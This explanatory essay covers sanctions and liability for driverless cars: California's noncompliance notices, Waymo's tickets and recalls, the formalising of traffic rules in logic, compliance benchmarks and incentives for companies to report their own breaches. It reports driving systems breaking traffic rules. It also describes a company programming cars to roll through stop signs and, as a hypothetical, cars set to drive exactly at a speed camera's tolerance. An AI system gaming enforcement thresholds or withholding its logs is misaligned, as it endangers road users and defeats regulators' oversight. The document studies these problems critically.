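# Sanctions for Autonomous Systems That Break Rules: How Penalties and Liability Could Make Them Reliable

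## Traffic rules, sanctions and what changes when the driver is software

Sanctions for autonomous systems are the penalties, restrictions and liabilities that an authority imposes when a machine breaks a rule with no person at the controls. The idea comes from the law that governs people, where a breach is any behaviour that a rule forbids, whether or not it hurts anyone. Road traffic is the main example because driverless cars already break traffic rules in public and governments have to respond. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the fleet of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, at 4,488 vehicles.

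Fines, licence points and lawsuits influence human drivers through memory, worry and habit. A driving program has none of these, so a penalty would have to make it more reliable in some other way.

### One red light, two drivers

In California, a driver caught by police running a red light faces a base fine of $100 under the Judicial Council of California's *Uniform Bail and Penalty Schedules* (2026). State and county penalties, a surcharge and court fees raise the total to $486. The driver also gets one point on their licence. Two points within twelve months bring a warning letter from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), three bring a notice that it intends to suspend the licence, and four bring a year's probation, which includes a six-month suspension. A driver caught running four red lights in a year therefore pays $1,944 and cannot legally drive for six months.

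Until the middle of 2026, the officer could do very little if an empty robotaxi ran the same light. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn and pulled it over. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that they wrote no ticket, because their citation books "don't have a box for 'robot'", and told the company about the fault instead. Jalopnik's *Police Can't Ticket Driverless Waymo For Illegal U-Turn* explained that California law at the time let officers ticket only human drivers for moving violations. The same rule would have prevented a ticket for running a red light.

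Since 1 July 2026, an officer in California can issue a notice of noncompliance to an autonomous vehicle's manufacturer, which must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours under the DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). The memo doesn't mention fines or points. Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesman, said in *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* that the notice goes to the manufacturer because it is "the entity responsible for correcting the behavior". On this reasoning, the manufacturer gets the notice because it can fix the problem, whereas a person gets a ticket for having done something.

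### The rule and the penalty are separate things

Philosophers divide rules into regulative and constitutive norms, terms that John Searle made standard. A regulative norm requires, forbids or permits behaviour that could exist without the norm. The red-light rule is regulative because people were driving across junctions before traffic lights were invented. A constitutive norm creates the thing it governs. Licensing rules are constitutive because without them there would be plastic cards but no valid driving licences.

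Computer scientists who build rule systems for software agents have put this into formal notation. In de Brito, Hübner and Boissier (2019), *Coupling the normative regulation with the constitutive state management*, a constitutive rule has the form "*x* counts as *y* once event *t* has happened and while condition *m* holds". Their running example is an auction, where raising a hand counts as a bid. Similarly, a card counts as a valid licence once the DMV has issued it and while no suspension is in force.

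Regulative norms depend on constitutive ones. A rule about what drivers must do needs another rule about who counts as the driver, which is the problem the San Bruno police faced. For most of the history of motoring, nobody had to spell that out. In *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2019) points out that transport law mostly assumes there is a driver, and that the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic even requires one in every moving vehicle.

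In *Regulative rules*, Reiland (2023) describes a rule as having a general content of the form "if C, doing A is required" (or prohibited, or permissible), which includes no penalty. The rule is in force because an authority enacted it or a community accepted it, and it applies to anyone who meets its conditions. A visitor to New York comes under the city's traffic rules even if nobody mentions them. Reiland sides with the critics, above all H. L. A. Hart, of the nineteenth-century legal theorist John Austin, who thought of law roughly as general orders backed by threats. On Austin's view, a traffic rule would be a threat such as "stop, or pay $486". Reiland's account seems right for the U-turn in San Bruno, where the prohibition was in force but the police had no sanction they could attach to the breach.

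The same separation appears in the formal model that de Brito and colleagues borrow for their regulative norms. It gives each norm six parts: the agent it binds, the condition that activates it, the state the agent must maintain, the condition that deactivates it, a repair condition and a deadline for the repair. In one of their examples, the norm activates when the agent starts driving, and the agent must not cross a red light until it stops driving. If it crosses, the norm moves to a "violated" state. Paying the fine before the deadline repairs the violation, and missing the deadline moves the norm to "failed".

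In the model, an agent that crosses on red and pays the fine finishes in the same state ("deactivated") as an agent that never crossed. This is fine as bookkeeping, but it treats the fine as a price, so an agent that runs every red light and pays promptly still has a clean record. Anything that makes a sanction improve behaviour has to come from outside the notation.

### What sanctions are for

Lawmakers want sanctions to serve several purposes, and a single sanction does not always serve them all. Sanctions deter both the offender and others who hear about the penalty by making a breach worse for the offender than compliance. They can also correct behavior, as when a driver receives a warning letter early enough to change. A suspension keeps a dangerous driver off the road if the driver obeys it, even if the driver has learned nothing. Damages compensate victims. Sanctions also express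 blame, and each ticket leaves a record that insurers and regulators can use.

Some of these purposes carry over to software drivers better than others. Removal works in almost the same way. In November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's cars from California's freeways after several had driven into construction zones. A car that stays off the freeway cannot drive into a closed freeway lane, regardless of its software. Compensation only requires someone with enough money to pay it. The information in a ticket may even be more useful, since a breach by one robotaxi is evidence about every other car that runs the same program.

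Deterrence and correction are harder because both work by influencing a decision, and for software somebody first has to find out who made that decision and when. Blame is the strangest case. Few people would find it satisfying to blame a car, but Chesterman, writing about the first pedestrian to die after a self-driving car hit her, observes that most people also find it wrong for nobody to answer for such a death.

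### How a sanction reaches a person

For a traffic sanction to change how a person drives, five things have to happen.

1. The driver knows the rule.
2. Somebody detects the breach.
3. Somebody traces it to the driver.
4. The driver feels the cost.
5. The driver behaves differently afterwards.

A failure at any link breaks the chain. If a camera photographs a car running a red light but misses the number plate, it detects the violation without tracing it to anyone. If a wealthy driver pays a $486 fine without noticing, the first three links hold but the fourth fails.

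Detection usually seems to be the weak point in traffic enforcement. Criminologists generally find that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity. A driver who is sure that nobody is watching an empty junction at night has little reason to care whether the fine is $486 or twice that, but a visible camera gives the driver a reason to care at every crossing. People also tend to give little weight to a penalty that is both unlikely and delayed.

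That last point is a reason for caution in applying the finding to companies, because the finding is partly about human psychology. A firm that multiplies the fine by the chance of paying it, as the usual penalty formula assumes, will respond the same way to a doubled fine as to a doubled detection rate. Real firms probably respond in a way that falls between what the formula predicts and what the night-time driver does.

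California studied its licence-points programme for nearly two decades. The California DMV's *CA's Neg-Op Treatment Program Evaluation System, 1976-1995* (2020) reviews the annual and biennial reports on how well the programme worked and how its benefits compared with its costs. ("Neg-op" stands for negligent operator, a driver with too many points.) The department used the results to improve the programme.

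Such a programme is hard to evaluate because, according to the California DMV's *Negligent-Operator Treatment Evaluation System* (2020), the interventions get more severe as the driver's record gets worse. Suspended drivers were therefore already worse drivers than those who received warning letters, so a higher crash rate after suspension does not show that suspension fails. Even if suspended drivers crash less often than they used to, part of the drop may be due to chance, since drivers reach the threshold after an unusually bad spell. A fair test needs drivers with similar records who get different treatment. Sanctions on robotaxis will raise the same problem, but while California has millions of drivers from whom to form comparable groups, it has only a handful of robotaxi companies, and no two of them are much alike.

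### What differs when the driver is software

The most obvious difference is that software does not fear punishment. Outside experiments in which researchers penalise AI agents directly, a sanction for a robotaxi's breach falls on a company, and it changes how the car drives only if people at the company decide to change the software, which they may decide isn't worth the trouble. Parking fines are a rough example, because a parking ticket attaches to the vehicle and needs no driver. *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026) relays figures from the City of San Francisco showing that Waymo received 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and 17 July 2026, at a total cost of $957,008, or about $115 a ticket. The monthly rate rose from roughly 350 in 2025 to more than 600 in 2026. The fines plainly did not end the illegal parking, but the figures do not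 prove that they had no effect, since a growing fleet could account for some or all of the rise.

The second difference is scale. When a driving program misreads a junction, every vehicle running the same version is liable to misread it too, whereas a person's mistake is confined to one driver. Rivers reports that Waymo's recall in November 2026 covered all 4,488 of its vehicles, after some had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Suppose each of those cars passes 200 traffic lights a day. A fault that shows up once in 100,000 crossings would then produce about nine red-light breaches a day across the fleet. A human driver with the same fault and the same daily driving would run a red light about every 500 days, too rarely for a points system to detect the fault.

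The maker can also quickly change how a whole fleet drives, whereas human drivers change their habits slowly and one at a time. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the company handled the November recall with a software update while the taxis stayed in service. A sanction in one place can also change driving elsewhere. After California's freeway order, Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo had also restricted freeway driving in its other markets, where the California DMV has no authority.

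A quick software rewrite may still be a bad one, though. The November order came after three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 and another appeared to try to get past a rolling police roadblock. The company had already faced restrictions and taken corrective measures after similar incidents on 18 May, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. Detection and tracing had worked, the company had every reason to care, and engineers could update the whole fleet, but similar breaches happened again within six months.

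Finally, the car keeps logs. Chesterman recounts what investigators learned about the Uber test vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle, and 1.3 seconds before impact it determined that the car needed to brake hard. No human driver could give such an account of the last moments before a crash. The record led back to a human decision to turn off emergency braking in order to reduce the potential for erratic driving. To prevent similar deaths, a sanction has to influence such decisions, which are made months before a crash. But the company normally holds the logs and has reason to delay handing over the damaging ones.

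### Autonomy, reliability and prevention by design

Herzberg's death also shows why "autonomous" needs a definition. Chesterman separates automated functions, such as cruise control, which a driver supervises, from autonomous operation, in which the vehicle makes decisions without input from a driver. The standard scale, from the engineering body SAE, has six levels. At level two the car can steer, brake and accelerate, but a person must watch the road. At level three the system monitors the road, and the person only has to respond when it alerts them. At level four the car can stop itself if nobody responds, and at level five it never needs a person. The Uber car was in theory level two, but its safety driver, who police said was probably streaming a television show, seems to have treated it as level three.

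For the purpose of sanctions, a system is autonomous to the extent that it selects its actions without a human choosing or supervising them at the time. Even a highly autonomous system need not have free will or desires.

Reliability is how consistently a system does what the rule requires, across situations and software versions. A car that obeys 99.99 per cent of all signals may still fail at most construction closures, if closures are rare enough. An update that fixes this problem may cause failures elsewhere. Reliability also differs from a clean accident record. Waymo stressed that the incidents on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions, but the cars were still where they were not allowed to be.

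One way to make a car reliable without penalties is to build it so that it cannot break the rules. Researchers on software agents call this prevention by design "regimentation". The designer makes a breach impossible or blocks it beforehand, as a speed limiter does. The approach has narrow limits with human drivers, since nobody can install a red-light rule in a person. With software, it is probably the natural first choice for simple rules.

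Blocking violations in software is difficult where rules have exceptions, or where the car has to recognise a messy situation before any block can apply. A program that can never cross on red will stay put when a police officer waves it through, and disobeying the officer is also a breach. A ban on entering closed lanes does nothing if the software fails to detect that the lane is closed. Somebody also has to make the company install the block and keep it working. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes a rule that comes close to pure prevention. Local emergency officials can declare an electronic no-entry zone, for instance around a fire, and companies must direct their cars out of it within two minutes. If cars enter the zone anyway, the DMV can restrict or suspend the company's permit.

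## Writing the rule so that a machine's breach can be recognised

California's electronic no-entry zones have a boundary and a two-minute deadline, so anyone with a car's position log can tell whether it broke the rule. Most traffic law is less precise, because lawmakers wrote it for people who know roughly what "too close" or "careful" means, and for police officers and judges who can argue about the rest afterwards. An authority that wants to sanction a machine needs to define the breach so that everyone who checks the log against the definition reaches the same answer.

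McLachlan, Neil and colleagues (2021), in *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law*, call this difficulty the "semantic normative gap". Technical rules for manufacturers, such as brake standards, are precise and fairly easy to turn into code. Drivers' duties, such as driving with due care and attention, are vague so that they can cover situations nobody foresaw. When a person drives, the manufacturer is responsible for the brakes and the driver for when to press them. A company that runs driverless cars has to deal with both kinds of rule. Some drivers' duties barely carry over to these cars. For example, Rule 161 of the UK's Highway Code says drivers should use all their mirrors throughout a journey, which makes little sense for a car with sensors on every side.

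### A speed limit as a formula

A speed limit is about as precise as traffic law gets. To check it, software needs two numbers at every moment: the car's speed *v* and the limit *L* at the car's position. Researchers often write such rules in temporal logic, a family of formal languages for describing how things change over time. Its operator G means "always", so the rule becomes:

G (*v* ≤ *L*)

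Temporal logic also has the operators F ("eventually") and U ("until"). *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) points out that formalised traffic rules rely on "always" because drivers have to obey them throughout, whereas descriptions of dangerous events mostly need "eventually" and "until".

A variant called signal temporal logic works on measured quantities and gives a margin as well as a verdict on whether the rule was broken. For the speed limit, the margin is the smallest value of *L* − *v* during the trip. A car that peaks at 48 km/h in a 50 km/h zone has a margin of 2 km/h, and one that peaks at 53 km/h has a margin of −3 km/h. A negative margin means a breach, and its size can be used to scale the penalty.

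Even here somebody has to make choices. The map may give a limit of 50 where a roadworks sign gives 30. Dutch law settles this by putting temporary signs above permanent ones and by applying the lowest limit when several conflict. Speed sensors also have errors. If the reading can be off by 2 km/h, a reading of 51 proves nothing, and an enforcer who wants to be sure might use this condition instead:

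F ( G[0 s, 3 s] (*v*measured > *L* + 2) )

A car breaches the rule if its measured speed stays more than 2 km/h above the limit for three seconds. But a company that knows the tolerance can program every car to drive at exactly 2 km/h above the limit. Human drivers also exploit the tolerance in speed cameras, but they can't hold their speed that steadily.

### A safe distance as two formulas

German law requires a driver, "as a rule", to keep far enough back to stop behind the vehicle in front even if it brakes suddenly. Turning this into a number takes some physics. Suppose the rear car travels at speed *v*r, takes a reaction time *δ* to respond and then brakes at *a*r. The front car brakes from speed *v*f at *a*f. The rear car needs a gap of at least:

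*d*safe = *v*r*δ* + *v*r²/(2*a*r) − *v*f²/(2*a*f)

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car covers. The rule then becomes G (*d* ≥ *d*safe) whenever there is a vehicle ahead. Researchers at Mobileye proposed a stricter version, responsibility-sensitive safety, which also assumes that the rear car may speed up during its reaction time.

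The formula is exact, but the statute does not give its inputs. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres a second (108 km/h), and the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car at 6 m/s². The safe distance is about 49 metres with a human-like reaction time of one second, and about 25 metres with a machine's reaction time of, say, 0.2 seconds. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022), which measured how closely real drivers follow the German rule, used a three-second gap, which would be 90 metres at this speed. All three distances are defensible readings of the same sentence of law, and a car that keeps 30 metres back satisfies only the 25-metre one.

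That leaves "as a rule". Lukas Westhofen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center worked on this with a carmaker, a law firm and a software company, and describe the result in a paper that Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer (2022) published in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*. Nobody can list every exception to the distance rule in advance, so they wrote two conditions instead of one:

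- Certain compliance: for every pair of vehicles, if one follows the other and the situation *might* be ordinary, the distance is large enough.
- Certain breach: for some pair of vehicles, one follows the other, the situation is *definitely* ordinary, and the distance is not large enough.

In their example, a situation might be ordinary if neither vehicle belongs to a convoy, and it is definitely ordinary if the car is also travelling at more than 10 metres a second. A car moving at 5 metres a second, two metres behind another, just after a light turns green meets neither the test for certain compliance nor the test for certain breach, so a person has to look at it. This seems better for sanctions than a single formula, because the automatic penalty applies only to clear cases.

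Westhofen and colleagues found more than 160 German rules that matter on highways and formalised 111 of them, 62 per cent completely. The rest depended on terms they could define only in part or not at all. Fewer than 60 of the roughly 600 terms accounted for all of these gaps, and about half of those were vague legal concepts. A word must also have the same meaning in the program as it has for the lawyers. If the lawyers' definition of "vehicle" does not require wheels, but engineers train the perception system only on wheeled vehicles, the car may behave unlawfully around rail vehicles even if the logic is correct.

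### The solid line and the stopped lorry

Suppose a lorry has broken down on a two-lane road with a solid white centre line, and a driverless car comes up behind it. If the car's engineers wrote the rule as G (not crossing the line), the car and all the traffic behind it wait for the tow truck.

British law anticipates this. Under Rule 129 of the Highway Code, a driver may cross the line to pass a stationary vehicle if that is necessary and the road is clear. Logicians call a rule like this defeasible, meaning that its conclusion holds unless an exception defeats it:

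- Crossing is prohibited IF the line is solid AND no exception applies.
- An exception applies IF the vehicle ahead is stationary AND passing it is necessary AND the road is clear.

Each condition in the exception now needs its own translation. "Clear" is the easiest. If the car needs 40 metres to pull out, pass the lorry and return, the manoeuvre takes eight seconds at 5 metres a second. An oncoming car at 50 km/h covers about 111 metres in that time. Adding the first car's 40 metres, the road is clear only if nothing is coming for roughly 150 metres. "Stationary" is harder, because a lorry at the back of a queue for a red light is stationary too, and a car that pulls out to pass it ends up on the wrong side of the road beside a line of traffic. A person would look for hazard lights or a driver standing on the verge with a phone. For "necessary", somebody has to decide how long the car must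 wait before passing, which could be anything from ten seconds to ten minutes.

Defeasible logic also handles conflicts between rules, provided the law ranks them. In the Netherlands, a police officer's instructions override traffic lights and signs, and lights override right-of-way signs. A car may therefore pass a red light when an officer waves it through. A programmer can either have the software reason with the ranking directly or convert the ranking beforehand into explicit exceptions, so that the red-light rule ends with "unless an officer signals otherwise".

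A third method ranks the rules and lets the car break the least important one when it cannot obey them all. *Overview of Tools Supporting Planning for Automated Driving* (2020) describes a "rule book" of this kind for cases where a car has to break a rule for a higher goal, such as avoiding a collision. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) takes a similar approach. "Lexicographic" means that the planner compares options on the top rule first and goes on to the next only if there is a tie.

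The lorry example shows a weakness in ranking rules. Suppose the order is "no collisions", "stay behind the solid line", then "don't block traffic", and each option is scored by its collisions, seconds over the line and seconds of blocked traffic. Waiting ten minutes scores (0, 0, 600) and passing scores (0, 8, 0). The options tie on collisions, so the second number decides, and the car waits however long the lorry stays. If the last two rules swap places, the car will cross a solid line to spare the traffic behind it a single second. No order of the three rules gives the sensible answer, which is to wait a while and then pass carefully. The written exception works better for the lorry, while ranking is more useful in emergencies that nobody wrote an exception for, such as a child running into the road.

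### Two attempts at the Highway Code

Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022), in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, went through all 307 rules of the Highway Code by hand and wrote 313 rules in Prolog, a logic programming language. They left out rules that make no sense for a driverless car, such as the one against wearing tinted glasses in poor visibility. Their program, RoTRA, gives advice, and the car makes the decision. The car sends RoTRA a context (standard or emergency), its beliefs about the road and its intentions. A rule applies if the context matches and the car's beliefs and intentions include everything the rule lists. RoTRA returns the actions of every applicable rule, labelled "must" if the rule has legal backing or "should" if it is only advice. For example, if a car leaves a patch of fog with its fog lights on, RoTRA advises that it must turn them off.

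Collenette and colleagues tried it in a simple grid world with a traffic light, a slow vehicle to overtake and a right turn across oncoming traffic. One simulated car obeyed all the advice. Another, named "morally bankrupt", obeyed only the "must" actions and otherwise hurried. Both stopped at red lights. The morally bankrupt car overtook safely but stayed in the overtaking lane, and it made the right turn in front of oncoming traffic. The researchers would fail it on a driving test, even though it was technically driving legally.

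Consideration for others is itself a "must" in the Highway Code, and RoTRA sent that instruction to the car, but nobody had defined it in terms the car could act on. Collenette and colleagues suggest that the precise "should" rules can partly stand in for this vague duty, which seems right for the cases they tested. They noticed that the Code ranks its rules, with instructions from police officers at the top, but they did not build the ranking into RoTRA. The program also does not check whether its recommendations conflict, and it relies entirely on what the car reports. If the car fails to detect poor visibility, RoTRA does not apply the headlight rule and finds no breach.

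Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025), in *Mind the Gaps*, covered much less of the Code, Rules 170 to 183 on junctions, but went further into what happens after a breach. They wrote the rules in Logical English, a restricted form of English that people can read and software can translate into Prolog, so that human and machine drivers could share one text. Their simulation has three roads and two junctions, with cars, ambulances and pedestrians. Monitors acting as traffic cameras log a "potential violation" when a vehicle has a red light and is not stopped. A separate validator then checks whether that vehicle had permission to go. Crossing on red is a punishable violation for an ordinary car, but for an ambulance the violation is "mitigated" and carries no penalty.

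This division of labour suits real enforcement. A camera can apply a crude rule to everything it sees, and a slower process with more information can judge the excuses. The crude rule must still be worded carefully. Taken literally, "red light and not stopped" also describes a car that is braking towards the line, unless the monitor watches only the junction. Sartor and colleagues assume that the sensors are right, leave a fuller treatment of rule priorities for later and report no error rates. Their simulation therefore shows that the design can work, but not how often it would.

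### How often driving systems comply

Once a rule is written as a formula, researchers can count breaches. Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026), in *TrafficSignBench*, wrote automatic checkers for 34 traffic signs and tested 17 planners, the part of a driving system that chooses where the car goes. The eight standard planners obeyed the sign and reached the destination in 2.9 to 9.0 per cent of cases. One of them reached its destination in 73.7 per cent of cases, but did so without breaking the rule in only 2.9 per cent of cases.

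These figures are less damning than they look, because nobody had given those planners explicit access to the rules and the researchers set traps, such as making the forbidden road the shortest way to the destination. After the researchers retrained one planner on example drives that obeyed the signs, its joint score rose from 5.9 to 72.3 per cent. It broke the rule on the sign in only 3.4 per cent of 5,800 test runs, and in most of its other failures it obeyed the sign but didn't reach the destination. To check that the planner had learned the signs, Smirnova and colleagues hid each sign's identity in a subset of 580 runs, and compliance dropped from 90.3 to 28.9 per cent.

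Compliance was below average, at only about 81 per cent, at crosswalks and roundabouts, where the right action depends on what other people do. The planners also received the sign information directly, rather than having to detect signs through a camera, and mostly faced one rule at a time. On real roads, several traffic rules can apply at once or conflict, and *DriveCombo* (2026) offers a benchmark for how language models reason about such cases.

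For *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) put compliance monitors in 20 autonomous vehicles at a national competition in China, where the physical cars drove on real roads among virtual traffic. More than half of the systems failed to yield properly to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles and pedestrians at crosswalks. Seventeen of the 20 (85 per cent) crossed lane markings illegally, in some cases double solid yellow lines. The 85 per cent is the share of systems that did this at least once in 15 scenarios designed to provoke violations, not how often they did it. The entrants came from research institutions, so we can infer little about commercial robotaxis from their results.

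A language model derived the rules for Jian and colleagues' monitor from the text of Chinese traffic law, which could save the years of manual work that went into the German and British projects. On a test set annotated by people, the model's word-overlap score (where 1 is a perfect match) was 0.733 for obligations and 0.772 for prohibitions, roughly double the scores of the best alternative method. Experts also confirmed the violations that the monitor flagged in the field. But the overlap scores are too low for an authority to fine anyone based only on the rules the model derived.

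### When breaking the rule is better driving

Collenette and colleagues build on work on Dutch traffic law by Henry Prakken, a scholar of AI and law. Prakken considers three ways to make a car conform to the law. Engineers can prevent violations by design, give the car the ability to reason about the law as it drives, or train it on examples. Prakken argues that prevention by design has limited value on open roads, because designers can't predict everything the car will meet, and that training can't guarantee compliance. All three approaches need a formal version of the law. Because one rule can override another, engineers can't judge a behaviour by checking it against a single rule.

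Prakken thinks existing logic is well suited to representing the structure of traffic law, including its exceptions and priorities. But it handles vague terms poorly and provides no way to recognise when a situation calls for an exception that nobody wrote. Past court decisions are too few and too varied to fill the gap, so Prakken favours detailed standards that government, industry and perhaps insurers develop together.

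Prakken also holds that traffic law should guide a car's behaviour but not be the only thing that does. Some illegal driving is socially acceptable, such as going slightly over the limit when the surrounding cars do the same, or passing a stopped vehicle where changing lanes is forbidden but nothing is coming. Too much caution can also be illegal. Police in California once stopped a Google car that was holding up traffic at 24 miles an hour in a 35 zone. A car that follows every rule exactly will also drive differently from the cars around it. The drivers in *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* broke the safe-distance rule by around 10 per cent on average, so other cars will probably keep cutting in front of a car that leaves the full gap.

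But a company should not be the one to write the exceptions. A person who crosses a solid line makes one decision on one road and risks a fine for it. As Sartor and colleagues observe, people weigh the chance of being caught and the size of the fine against the time they save, whereas developers have to settle an autonomous car's general behaviour when they build it. A company could make the same calculation once for thousands of cars, and it earns money from faster trips. In early 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars in the United States because their driver-assistance software could roll through some all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles an hour when it detected nobody nearby. Many people drive like that, but Tesla had in effect changed the stop-sign rule for its customers without giving the people crossing at those junctions a say.

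This reply is convincing for exceptions that a company plans in advance. If rolling stops are harmless, the company can make that case to the lawmaker, who can change the rule for everyone. The reply is less convincing for real emergencies, where there is no time to ask and a ban on any breach could kill someone. In those cases it is probably sensible to let the car break the rule, keep the record and have somebody outside the company decide afterwards whether the breach was justified.

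### Three standards for a breach

Under the simplest standard, the letter of the rule, a car has committed a breach if its log satisfies the formula for a certain breach. This standard is easy to apply, hard to dispute, and gives companies a clear target. But it treats a car that swerves over a solid line to miss a child the same as one that does so to save time. It also can't be applied to the morally bankrupt car's right turn until someone expresses consideration as a formula.

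The second standard is whether a careful and competent human driver would have done the same, and the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 builds on it. It covers vague duties and excuses justified breaches without a list of exceptions. But a person has to judge each case, and the comparison fits poorly where machines and people differ. In the example above, a careful human at 108 km/h needs a gap of about 49 metres, and a quick machine needs about 25. A machine that keeps 30 metres back can stop in time, but a human who drove that close would be reckless. In other cases the human standard excuses too much, because a momentary lapse that any good driver might have is more serious when it is a fault in every car of the fleet.

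A third option is to ignore single events and measure the fleet's rate of breaches per opportunity. This fits software well, because the rate describes the program that all the cars share. The regulator has to count both breaches and opportunities separately for each rule, because a planner with 96.6 per cent compliance overall can have only 81 per cent at crosswalks.

A low breach rate is easy to verify statistically in common situations. If the true breach rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no breach in *n* independent opportunities is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3/*p*. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars run fewer than one red light in 100,000, a company therefore needs about 300,000 crossings without a breach. A fleet of Waymo's size, at 200 lights per car per day, makes that many crossings in about eight hours.

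A breach rate takes longer to verify in rare situations. If the same fleet meets 20 freeway closures a day, showing a rate below one in 1,000 takes 3,000 encounters without a breach, or 150 days, and a software update in the meantime may restart the count. A rate also implies that some breaches are acceptable, which is hard to explain to pedestrians.

The standards work better together. The letter of the rule can determine what goes on the record, since software can apply it to every trip. The careful-driver standard can then determine whether a recorded event deserves a sanction, much as the validator does in the Logical English system. The rate can show whether the fault lies in the program, even when each event looks excusable. One car that crosses a solid line to pass a stopped lorry has probably done the right thing, but a fleet that does so 50 times a day at the same junction is probably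 mistaking a queue for a breakdown.

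## Detecting breaches and getting honest reports

An authority can check a log against a formula only if it has the log. With driverless cars, the company keeps the log, and everyone else has partial records, such as an officer's notes, a photograph, a complaint or a crash report.

### What people outside the company see

A police officer can see a breach and judge the circumstances, but officers can watch only a few places at once. In California, the officer leaves the notice of noncompliance in the car with the registration papers, for the manufacturer to pass on to the DMV. Police don't have to send the DMV a copy, and according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), it is unclear how they could check that the notice arrived. The DMV therefore relies on the company to hand over evidence against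 itself. Sending a duplicate straight to the DMV would fix this. Once the DMV has a notice, it can request the video of the stop and the car's speed, braking and steering data, which is far more than an officer could write down.

A traffic camera works all day, but it covers one place and usually one rule. Its photograph is only useful if the law makes somebody responsible for the car. San Francisco sends speed-camera fines to the registered owner, so it can issue one even when the driver's seat is empty. California's older red-light camera programmes, by contrast, rely on a picture of the driver's face.

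Complaints come mostly from people whose way is blocked by the car. San Francisco officials warned in January 2023 that emergency calls about stalled robotaxis probably covered only a fraction of the stops, partly because many people would not think of dialling 911. The DMV learned of such stops only from social media and the news. During a blackout on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, and the city's dispatchers called the company 31 times. If each call concerned one stop, the calls covered 2 per cent of the stops, but this is not a true detection rate because one call may have covered several cars. A stalled car is also about as visible as a breach can be, whereas hardly anybody will report a car that follows too closely for ten seconds.

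### Crash reports, recorders and logs

Companies must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. The California State Assembly counted 927 such reports in the twelve months before June 2026. Companies write these reports themselves, and they do not have to file one when a car runs a red light without hitting anything.

California's April 2026 rules go further. Companies must also report system failures, miles travelled and each time a person has to move a driverless car stuck in a traffic lane. For test vehicles, they must report hard braking, which the rules define as deceleration above 5 m/s² for at least half a second that cuts the speed by 3 m/s or more, on roads with a limit of at least 35 miles an hour. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid rides, also requires more detail on incidents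 and stoppages under its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles*. These reports can reveal problems, but a car can cross a solid line every day without triggering any of them.

Nearly all new cars carry an event data recorder, which saves readings such as speed and braking from the moments before a crash. US law does not require one, but it sets standards for those that carmakers install. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) raised the standard from 5 seconds of data at two readings a second to 20 seconds at ten, or from roughly 10 readings to 200. Carmakers objected that they would have to redesign hardware to fit more memory and backup power. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) therefore delays the change, which will apply to 25 per cent of a large carmaker's new vehicles from September 2028 and to all of them from September 2031. Even then, the recorder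 will save data only after a trigger such as a sharp impact or an airbag deployment.

A separate device, the data storage system for automated driving, mainly records whether the person or the software was in control. United Nations Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires one that stores a time stamp when the lane-keeping system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over or begins an emergency manoeuvre. China's mandatory standard for these recorders began to apply to new models in January 2026. In the United States, a group from the engineering body IEEE asked NHTSA to adopt its standard for them, but the 2026 rule changed only the timetable for crash recorders. These devices help most in cars that people and software take turns driving, because in a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel it is already clear that the software was driving.

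The company's logs cover nearly everything else, including video, the objects the software detected and the commands it gave. The record of detected objects omits anything the software failed to recognise, such as a closed lane, so an inspector also needs the raw video.

The company therefore has almost complete evidence of its own breaches, but it has good reason not to share that evidence, because each disclosure can bring a penalty, a lawsuit or a restriction on its permit.

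### A discount for owning up

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows how an authority can make confession worthwhile without weakening deterrence. In the basic model, a person gains a benefit *b* from a harmful act. The authority examines people with probability *p*, and those it catches pay *s*. Someone who cares only about the average penalty commits the act if *b* ≥ *ps*. If the authority offers a smaller charge, *r*, to anyone who reports the act, offenders will report when *r* ≤ *ps*.

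Suppose the authority catches one breach in ten and the fine is $10,000. The expected fine is then $1,000, so if the authority reduces the fine to $999 for companies that report themselves, a company that has committed a breach does better by reporting it. Deterrence is practically the same, because a company that stood to gain $1,500 from the breach will commit it with or without the reduced fine, and one that stood to gain $500 won't commit it in either case. But the authority no longer has to examine companies that confess.

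Confessions can save little money on checks. If 10,000 trips include 200 breaches and each check costs $500, checking one trip in ten costs $500,000. If all 200 offenders confess, the authority checks one in ten of the other 9,800 trips, which costs $490,000. Kaplow and Shavell add in a footnote that early news of a toxic spill can help people limit the damage. Early warning is probably the main benefit for driverless cars, because one honest report can reveal a fault in the whole fleet.

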